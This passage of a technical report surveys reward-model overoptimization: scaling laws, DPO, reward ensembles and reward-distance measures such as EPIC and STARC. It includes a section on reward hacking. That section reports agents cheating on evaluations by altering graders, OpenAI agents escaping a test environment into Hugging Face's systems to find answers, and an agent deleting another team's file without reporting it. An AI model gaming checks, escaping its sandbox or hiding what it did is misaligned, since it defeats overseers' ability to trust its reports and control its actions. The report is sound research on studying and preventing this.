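Larger proxies did better. For both methods, b fell smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Under reinforcement learning, a stayed nearly constant, so a larger proxy helped almost entirely by lowering b, which reduced the harm from its errors. If a starts at 3b and stays fixed, lowering b by 10% moves the peak in true reward from 55 nats to 106.

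More data also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty acted like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

The law also suggests what fresh labels are worth. Suppose developers split the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new proxy before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is:

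k · (d/k) · (a − b · ln(d/k)) = d(a − b · ln d + b · ln k)

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high, because each round covers the distance to the old peak and adds the same gain. No real system could improve like this forever, so a and b must eventually change. Still, the calculation supports the view that correction can make up for a rough proxy, at least for errors that new labels reveal.

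### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's choices. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives every output of any policy an implied score, equal to λ times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its base probability, plus a constant for each prompt. DPO adjusts the policy so that these scores predict which answers people preferred, which means the policy still contains a learned proxy.

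Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as KL increased. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

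Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N law, fitted about as well, so we can't tell from these measurements which curve is right. Overoptimization also depended on model size and training method. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization.

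Rafailov and colleagues also corrected for length, since DPO is known to favour long answers. The correction changed how win rates varied with KL but did not stop the decline, so the models were exploiting more than length.

### Combining several reward models

Reward models that make different mistakes may not all overrate the same answer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxy reward models on the same data from different random starting points. They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for how much the scores vary.

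To imitate disagreement among human raters, they also ran the experiment with a quarter of the gold model's labels reversed. Best-of-N overoptimized the plain average but not the lowest score or the penalized average, even at 12,500 samples. With these noisy labels, combining proxies raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single proxy, compared with about 30% with clean labels.

Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious combinations reduced overoptimization on their own but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to stop it. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

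Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, got a less reassuring result using human preference data. They pretrained five versions of a language model from different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate each other's top-scoring answers.

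Combining reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than combining models from a single run, which takes less compute and is what Coste and colleagues had done. Neither kind of ensemble fully stopped policies from exploiting the reward models' errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and chat assistants overused stock formats. All the reward models in an ensemble scored these faults highly, so their scores did not reveal them.

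An ensemble can detect only the errors on which its members disagree. Random errors from training often cause disagreement, but every member learns the raters' mistakes and any habits that the preference data reward.

### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of preference data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. If developers have M comparisons and allow the policy a KL divergence of K, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows like the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

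Their model is close to the one Marklund and colleagues used to count the bits in a safe objective. Every possible answer has an independent true reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The gain over a base policy that knows nothing about rewards then obeys:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof gives two upper bounds on the gain. One depends on K and would hold even for a policy that knew every reward. Under the base policy, the chosen answer's reward is normally distributed, so by a standard inequality about divergence, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

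M limits how well the policy can do because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The best of n draws from a normal distribution beats the average by at most σ√(2 ln n), because higher values quickly become rare.

Aouad and colleagues also give a method that comes close to the limit. It compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which gives a full ranking with M comparisons. It then draws about eᴷ of the suitable answers at random and returns the highest-ranked one. The gain is roughly σ√(2 · min{K, ln(p√(2M))}). Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, this gain and the upper limit differ by a factor of at most about 1.4 when K and M are large. Noisy labels don't change the form of the law, but it may take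 more comparisons before the law holds.

The table gives the limit from M alone, in standard deviations of true reward, for two values of p.

| Comparisons | Useful KL budget, p = 1 (nats) | Highest gain, p = 1 | Highest gain, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 |

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by a factor of about √(log 1,000,000 / log 1,000) = √2, or 1.4, and justifies only about 7 more nats of optimization. When each comparison bears on few prompts, the ceiling rises by a larger factor (1.8 for p = 0.01) but is lower across this range.

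To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed chat model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and they paired these answers to make up to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they chose the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest average gold score on 128 new prompts. They then repeated the analysis with the same answers reweighted by the exp(score/λ) formula.

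The square root of log M explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in these peaks with clean labels, and about 95% to 96% with noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold model's ranking. For the smallest proxy under best-of-N with clean labels, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80% for the square root of M and 57% for M.

Log M often fitted about as well as its square root. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.0% of the variation with clean labels and did very slightly better than the square root with noisy ones. A statistical test favoured the square root only for the two larger proxies with clean labels. Each fit used ten models and a range of M over which the two curves have nearly the same shape. The difference matters for extrapolation, because between a thousand comparisons and a million, a gain proportional to log M would double, while one proportional to the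 square root would grow by a factor of 1.4. That factor comes from the theory and is not a measured ratio, because the fitted curves also include a constant.

Gold scores for individual prompts were not normally distributed, so the law seems to hold even when its assumptions are not fully met. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human preferences or by training a policy. The law describes how high true reward can rise, but not the subsequent fall shown in Gao and colleagues' curves. If developers exceed the useful budget, true reward could level off or collapse, and the law does not predict which.

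### Sudden drops in more capable agents

All of these curves are smooth, so developers could see a decline coming. Gao and colleagues also found that making the policy more capable added little danger. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL.

Pan and colleagues got a different result with agents in simulated worlds. They varied the size of the agent's network, the length of its training, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations. Five of their nine faulty proxies lowered true reward, four of them abruptly. Above a certain network size, the agent switched to a different strategy, as with the car that does not merge onto the highway, and its proxy score jumped as true reward dropped.

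In a pandemic simulation, the larger network learned to impose restrictions before any visible signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, which the proxy rewarded, but the proxy did not include the political damage from restricting people for no apparent reason. In most of the nine cases, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so checking the correlation beforehand would not have revealed the problem.

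More capability didn't always lower true reward. In an Atari game where the proxy rewarded survival and penalized shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more true reward. The danger arises when strong agents can carry out a strategy that exploits the proxy and weak agents can't, because a curve fitted to the weak agents then contains no information about that strategy. This may also explain why the results differ from those of Gao and colleagues, whose policies only wrote short answers and differed in size by a factor of five.

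True reward can also fall simply because a model doesn't finish its answers. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a proxy that counted citations, legal jargon and words. As the proxy score rose, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. The model had learned to fill its 256-token limit, and most responses were cut off before the required answer line. On the roughly 35 questions it still answered, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training. Its legal ability may have survived, but most of its responses would have given a client no answer.

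### Agents that cheat on their tasks

Companies now sell agents that write code, use tools and work for hours. The proxy for these agents is often an automatic check, such as a set of tests, and they can cheat by satisfying the check without doing the task. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

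The security startup Gray Swan began publishing comparable rates of cheating in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The scenarios cover 11 environments and include repeated runs (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. Some of the rates below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

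| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates count against any simple rule that more capable systems exploit their objectives more. Some of the strongest models cheat least, and OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. Developers can evidently reduce ordinary cheating, though the rates don't show what they did or how hard they optimized each model. The averages also don't show where the cheating happens, since a model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%.

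*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification or altering the code that grades the work. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. The paper suggests that training suppresses cheating only while models can still solve the task honestly. Simple changes to the environment that blocked shortcuts cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or about 88%, and the models completed just as many tasks.

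The same model can also look safe or unsafe depending on how its users describe success. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work.

### What a gold reward model cannot show

Experiments with gold models measure how well one neural network imitates another, but not how well the gold model matches what people want. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch a second source of overoptimization and the main limitation of their work. Raters sometimes reward the appearance of success. In an early experiment at OpenAI, a simulated robot hand trained on people's judgements of video learned to place itself where it only seemed to be grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such judgements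 would score the trick highly, and a proxy that copied the gold model perfectly would show no overoptimization.

The gold model and the proxy may also share mistakes. Gao and colleagues built both from the GPT-3 family, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that reward models with a common origin overrate the same answers. If so, the gold score falls less than real quality does. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from different families, which reduces this risk but may not remove it, because both families were trained on large amounts of human writing.

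Gold scores also have no natural unit, so a fall of one standard deviation might mean a slightly worse summary or dangerous medical advice. Value fragility is a claim about losses of the second kind. The policies in these experiments were also too weak to manipulate their reward models deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may not hold for systems that can.

The riddle shows that a gold model can also be wrong. When Gao and colleagues used the proxy to choose among 30,000 answers, it picked one describing a pothole as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold model scored this answer 0.55 and the correct answer, "A sponge", 0.48, so the change from the right answer to the wrong one counts as an improvement in the experiment.

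## Which distances between reward functions limit the loss

Experiments with gold reward models can measure how far true reward falls only after someone has optimized the proxy. Developers would rather work out beforehand how much they could lose, by comparing the proxy with the true reward. For that they need a measure of distance between reward functions that guarantees a small loss when the distance is small. The numerical difference between the two rewards works badly for this purpose, although it is the obvious choice.

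### Large differences that change nothing

Suppose an agent's world has two states, A and B, and at each step the agent either stays or moves to the other state. Its designer wants it in B, so the true reward is 1 for a step that ends in B and 0 for a step that ends in A. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, here 0.9. An agent that moves from A to B and stays there earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

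| Step | True reward | Times 10 | Shaped | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0.1 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight-line distance from true reward | 0 | 12.7 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Best policy | Go to B | Go to B | Go to B | Go to A |

Multiplying every reward by 10 changes the numbers but not the best policy. The same is true of potential shaping, which developers use to speed up learning by rewarding progress. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. In the table, A has a potential of 0 and B has 10, so moving to B adds 9 to the reward, leaving B subtracts 10, and staying in B subtracts 1. Over a long run these changes cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. Under both rewards,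 moving to B and staying there earns a total of 10, and moving back and forth earns about 5.3.

The reversed reward is numerically by far the closest to the true one, but it sends the agent to the wrong state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that two reward functions can be numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders, or be far apart but rank them identically.

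If a proxy numerically differs from the true reward by only a small amount on every available option, it can cause only a small regret. What counts as small depends on the scale of the true reward. If the difference is large, the regret could be large or small.

### Proxies that never mislead

The strictest standard depends only on how the two reward functions rank policies. Skalse et al. (2022) call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and a developer could safely accept any policy change that improves the proxy.

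When policies can be random, it is very hard to ensure that raising the proxy score never lowers the true score. Suppose an assistant has three possible answers with true scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the proxy scores them 1, 0.4 and 0, which keeps them in the right order. An assistant that always gives the middle answer averages 0.6 on the true score and 0.4 on the proxy. One that picks the best or worst answer with equal probability averages 0.5 on both, so switching to this random policy raises the proxy score and lowers the true one.

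Unless two reward functions rank all policies identically, or one is trivial and gives every policy the same value, there is always a pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders. A policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. With these frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point, and each nontrivial reward function has a direction in which expected reward rises fastest. If those directions differ for two reward functions, some small step raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. Such a step is always possible from a random policy, because random policies leave room to move in any direction.

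The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, meaning all those within any fixed margin of the best one, or only nearly deterministic policies. Suppose the assistant gives the best answer 90% of the time. If it gives the middle answer the other 10% of the time, it averages 0.96 on the true score and 0.94 on the proxy. If it instead splits that 10% equally between the best and worst answers, it averages 0.95 on both. The proxy still ranks these two policies wrongly, but choosing the one it ranks higher now lowers the true score by only 0.01.

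If the assistant must always give the same answer, it has only three policies, and the proxy ranks them correctly. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without matching the true ranking exactly. Here, a proxy with scores of 1, 0 and 0 is an example, since it ties two answers but never reverses any. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the policies' visit frequencies don't all lie on a single line. On a line, any reward ranks the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or all equal. The theorem gives a designer little practical help, because choosing the right proxy requires knowing the true reward, and most language models sample their answers at random rather than always giving the same one.

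Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broader values, but they concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, although no robot is likely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may therefore never cause any harm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, based on whether the best policy for the proxy does worse than the base policy, is less strict. Unhackability is a yes-or-no standard that almost every proxy fails, so it can't distinguish a possible loss of 0.01 from a possible loss of everything.

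### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a graded measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It doesn't require training a policy. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a coverage distribution, which says how much weight each transition (a state, an action and the next state) gets in the comparison.
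2. For each state s, find m(s), the average reward for leaving s by a random action to a random next state. Call the average of these numbers M.
3. Canonicalize both rewards, which means putting them in a standard form without shaping. The reward for going from s to s′ becomes R(s, a, s′) + γ · m(s′) − m(s) − γ · M.
4. Compute the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards across the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.

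In the two-state world, the shaped reward has m(A) = 5, m(B) = −5 and M = 0, so its reward for moving from A to B becomes 10 − 4.5 − 5 = 0.5. For the true reward, m(A), m(B) and M are all 0.5, so the same step becomes 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.5. The two rewards also match on the other three steps. The shaped and rescaled rewards are therefore at distance 0 from the true reward, and the reversed one is at distance 1.

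Gleave and colleagues proved that EPIC limits regret:

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward, and K is a factor large enough that, at every time step, no transition is more than K times as likely under either reward's optimal policy as under the coverage distribution. The regret goes to zero as the distance does, but the bound can be extremely loose. In a ten-by-ten grid with four actions, uniform coverage guarantees only that K is at most 40,000. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100 points. With K at 40,000 and ‖R‖ at 0.5, the bound is below 100 only when the distance is below about three in a million.

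Coverage also matters in practice. In a simulated maze, Gleave and colleagues tested a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. When the transitions came from an expert who walked straight to the goal, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005, the same as the estimate for the true reward compared with itself. When the transitions also included half-random wandering, the distance was about 0.4. An agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4, while one trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

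EPIC is designed to ignore the environment's dynamics, meaning the probabilities of each next state, so it is useful when those might change. Suppose people rank three places A, B, C and the agent has learned the ranking A, C, B. The agent will go to A and look aligned until somebody closes A, and then it will go to C instead of B. A test of the agent's behaviour while A is open would miss the error, but EPIC can detect it.

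But step 2 averages over impossible transitions, such as a household robot teleporting across a room, and a learned reward may give these nonsensical scores. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduced DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which replaces those random next states with ones drawn from a model of the environment. In a simulated robot-arm task, Wulfe and colleagues compared two learned rewards whose trained policies earned 82.3 and 32.8. With transitions from random actions, EPIC put the worse reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for the better one), while DARD ordered them correctly (0.064 for the worse and 0.050 for the better). They gave no regret bound for DARD, and they found it unreliable where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward.

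### STARC: bounds in both directions

*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that use the dynamics more fully. Like EPIC, these distances put each reward in a canonical form, rescale it to a standard size, and then measure how far apart the results are. They differ from EPIC mainly in the canonical form.

Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both states has the same expected value as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, so replacing one reward function with the other should not change any policy. This equivalence depends on the probabilities, so a distance needs the dynamics to recognize it. Value-adjusted levelling is one canonical form that removes both this kind of difference and potential shaping. It fixes some policy, such as acting at random, and replaces each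 reward with how much better it is to take the action once and then follow the fixed policy than to follow the fixed policy from the start.

Every STARC distance d between the true reward and a proxy limits how much true reward a designer can lose by switching from one policy to another that the proxy ranks at least as high. The largest possible loss is between L · d and U · d, measured as a share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst possible policies. The constants L and U are positive and don't depend on which rewards the designer compares.

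The upper bound means that a small distance guarantees a small loss. The lower bound means that a small distance is also necessary if the designer wants protection against every switch of policy that doesn't lower the proxy reward. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors, so a fundamentally better one is unlikely. But a large distance doesn't prove that the best policy for the proxy is bad. For example, the agent that ranks C above B still goes to A while A is open.

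EPIC has neither guarantee in this form. Its upper bound depends on the overall size of the reward, which can be very large even when the agent's choices barely affect the total reward. It also has no lower bound, and Gleave and colleagues had already explained why no distance that ignores the dynamics could have one. In their example, the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, so all policies earn the same reward and no proxy can cause any loss. DARD lacks a lower bound in some environments because rewards for impossible transitions can still affect the distance.

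Skalse, Motwani and colleagues tested how well 223 distance measures correlated with regret, this time counting only the best policy for each reward. They used 49,152 pairs of rewards in random worlds with 32 states and four actions. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. Most of the best-performing distances were STARC ones. Changing how EPIC rescales and compares the canonical rewards reduced its correlation from 0.778 to 0.052.

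The distances are harder to estimate accurately in larger environments. On a simulated robot arm, the same researchers estimated a distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between the true reward and a shaped copy of it. The correct answer was 0. They estimated 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. These estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, but sampling noise had pushed the estimate for a perfect proxy almost halfway up the scale, so a developer with only that number couldn't have recognized the proxy as safe.

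### Why true reward turns down

A distance can also indicate when to stop optimizing. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the visit frequencies described above as coordinates for policies. The possible policies then fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. Each reward is an arrow pointing in the direction within the polytope that increases that reward fastest. The angle between two rewards' arrows is a STARC distance, and it is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies alike.

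A flat field with a wall along its northern edge can stand in for the polytope. Suppose the proxy rises fastest 20° east of north and the true reward 20° west of north, so the angle between them is 40°. A walker who starts 100 metres south of the wall and follows the proxy gains 0.77 units of true reward per metre. At the wall, the proxy's steepest route still open is due east, where each metre gains the walker 0.34 units of proxy reward but loses 0.34 units of true reward. After about 240 metres along the wall, the walker has lost all the true reward gained on the way to it.

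If the true reward had pointed only 10° away from the proxy, to 10° east of north, walking along the wall would have raised it. Closer proxies are safer because the true reward can start to fall at a face only if the angle between the two rewards exceeds the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to that face. As optimization continues, the path meets more faces and the proxy rises less and less steeply along it, so smaller and smaller errors can make the true reward start to fall.

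Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this. A designer who knows that the angle is at most θ should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its steepest possible slope. In the field, the slope drops to 0.34 at the wall, so the walker stops there if θ = 40°, where the threshold is 0.64, but continues if θ = 10°, where the threshold is 0.17.

The rule is pessimistic because it protects against every true reward within the angle. If the true reward were 40° to the other side of the proxy, it would point 60° east of north, and a walker who stopped at the wall would miss the chance to raise it faster than before by walking along the wall.

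Karwowski and colleagues ran about 30,000 trials in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and random environments, and true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. That figure depends on how they generated the proxies, by blending the true reward with a random one in varying proportions, so it isn't an estimate for learned reward models. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The median loss was about 0.1% in the random environments and more than 40% in grids with a cliff. Stopping early could not help where true reward would never have fallen. The rule makes most sense when a fall would be much worse than a missed gain.

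*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a related approach by training a policy against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one.

For language models, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that true reward has at most one turning point as pressure on the proxy rises, which would make it safe to stop at the first peak. This can't hold for every bounded true reward. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution whose average rises with pressure, and true reward goes up and down like a wave as the score increases, then average true reward also goes up and down as pressure rises. Even if there is only one peak, finding it requires measuring true reward as pressure rises.

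### What a designer would have to know

All these methods need facts that the designer of a large system usually lacks, such as the dynamics, meaning what follows from each action. The dynamics are simple when a chat assistant writes a single answer, because each new token is just added to the text. But nobody has a reliable model of them for an agent that deals with people, markets or other companies' computers.

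Sampling doesn't always make these distances practical to estimate. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out that a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC and DARD become inaccurate when most transitions are missing. STARC's usual canonical form requires estimating the long-run value of a policy, which can take nearly as much work as the training that these distances were meant to avoid. Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a distance that works better with sparse samples, but it lacks STARC's bounds.

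*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that errors in a learned model of the dynamics can reverse the ranking of policies, just as errors in the reward can, and calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the model puts at most 1% of the probability on the wrong next states. A policy can then score more than one point above another in the model and more than one point below it in reality only if the agent plans more than about 11 steps ahead. Cutting the model's error by a factor of 100 raises this limit to about 101 steps, which is still short for an agent that works for days.

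The more serious problem is that each distance takes the true reward as an input, and a designer who had the true reward could optimize it directly. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances for datasets that already contain the true rewards, but Gleave and colleagues say these are rarely available outside benchmarks. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the amount of training data, but their rule may offer no protection if the estimate is too low.

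Gleave and colleagues suggest two substitutes. One is to compare the proxy with a trusted stand-in for the true reward. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and the proxy is within 0.1 of the stand-in, the proxy is within 0.15 of the true reward, but someone still has to establish the 0.05. The other is to train many reward models by different methods and trust the largest group that agree. The risk is that the models share errors, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, where all the members gave high scores to the same faults.

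## Is accuracy on familiar cases enough?

Nobody has written down the true reward, so developers can't compute how far a proxy is from it. Instead, they usually collect a sample of answers, ask people to judge them, and measure how often or how badly the proxy disagrees. A low error is evidence that the proxy is accurate on cases like those in the sample. But optimization then moves the system towards whatever the proxy scores highest, and the sample may have included almost no cases of that kind.

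### A rare bad answer

Suppose people ask an assistant for the right dose of a medicine. The correct dose is worth 0.9, and a dose ten times too high is worth 0. The assistant that produced the data gave the tenfold dose once in 1,000 answers. A reward model scores the correct dose accurately, at 0.9, but gives the tenfold dose 1.0. Its average error on the data is only 0.001, and a test on 500 random answers has a 61% chance of including no tenfold dose. Yet the policy that maximizes the reward model's score always gives the tenfold dose, so the regret is 0.9.

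Fluri and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. They prove that a low enough average error rules it out, provided the data give some probability to every action in every situation. For a single answer, the argument is short. Let ε be the average error and m the smallest probability of any answer in the data. The errors on the truly best answer and on the proxy's favourite each count towards the average with a weight of at least m, so together they are at most ε/m. The proxy can prefer a worse answer only if those two errors make up the whole difference in true value. Therefore:

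regret ≤ ε / m

In the example, m is 0.001, so an average error below 0.0009 would have ruled out the tenfold dose. A similar bound, with extra factors, applies to tasks with many steps.

But how low the error must be depends on the data. If the tenfold dose appeared once in a million answers, the same mistake would add only a millionth to the average error. So for any error level ε a developer fixes in advance, a reward model can meet it on some data distribution and still cause high regret. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, this can happen whenever the actions of some bad policy make up less than a fraction ε of the data.

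Collecting more varied data may not solve this. If ε is 0.001 and there are 1,001 bad policies with no actions in common, they cannot each have a 0.001 share of the data, so at least one has too little coverage. A chat assistant could easily have that many bad policies, because it can give the same harmful advice in thousands of different wordings.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when developers penalize departures from the base policy. Suppose the base policy gives the tenfold dose once in a million answers, and training uses a KL penalty with λ = 0.1. By the earlier formula, the trained policy gives that dose half the time if the proxy scores it 0.1 · ln(1,000,000), or 1.38, higher than the correct dose. Scoring the dose that high adds only about 2.3 millionths to the proxy's average error.

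Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show how far optimization can magnify an error. They use the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

χ²(new ‖ old) = Σ new(x)² / old(x) − 1

The χ² divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and grows quickly when the new one favours something rare in the old one. The gap between a trained policy's average proxy score and its average true score is at most √(1 + χ²) times the reward model's root-mean-square error on the data. For a policy that always gives the one-in-1,000 dose, χ² is 999 and the root-mean-square error is 0.0316, so the bound is 31.6 × 0.0316 = 1.0. This equals the actual gap between the proxy score of 1.0 and the true score of 0.

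### A guarantee from correlation

*Correlated Proxies* uses the same idea to derive a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. As in the paper's definition of reward hacking, the proxy only has to correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behavior, so it can be very wrong about things the base policy never does.

For agents that take many steps, the paper compares policies by their occupancy measures, which are the visit frequencies of the previous section scaled to add up to 1:

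μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t)

For an assistant that writes single answers, the measure is just the probability of each answer. If r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy's occupancy measure, and χ² compares the new policy's measure with the base policy's, then:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

Each gain is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The difference "proxy minus r times true" then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Moving to a new policy can change the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Applying this to the difference and rearranging gives the bound.

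With a correlation of r = 0.9, √(1 − r²) is about 0.44. The bound then guarantees an improvement only if a policy raises the proxy by more than 0.44√χ² standard deviations, which is 0.44 for a χ² of 1 and 4.4 for a χ² of 100. With a correlation of 0.99, those thresholds would fall to 0.14 and 1.4.

The example with three outputs from the start of the report has a correlation of 0.88. Applying the bound to its policies gives:

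| λ | χ² from base | Guaranteed change in true score | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | +0.06 | +0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| 0.01 | 2.9 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| 0.005 | 23 | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Towards 0 | 49 | −0.37 | −0.34 |

A developer who chose the row with the best guarantee would stop at λ = 0.05, which is also the row with the best actual result. Calculating the guarantee requires only r, the proxy scores and the two policies' frequencies, whereas some distance measures require the true reward everywhere. People can estimate r by judging the base policy's ordinary behaviour, but the estimate can mislead if the sample misses a rare output that would have lowered the correlation.

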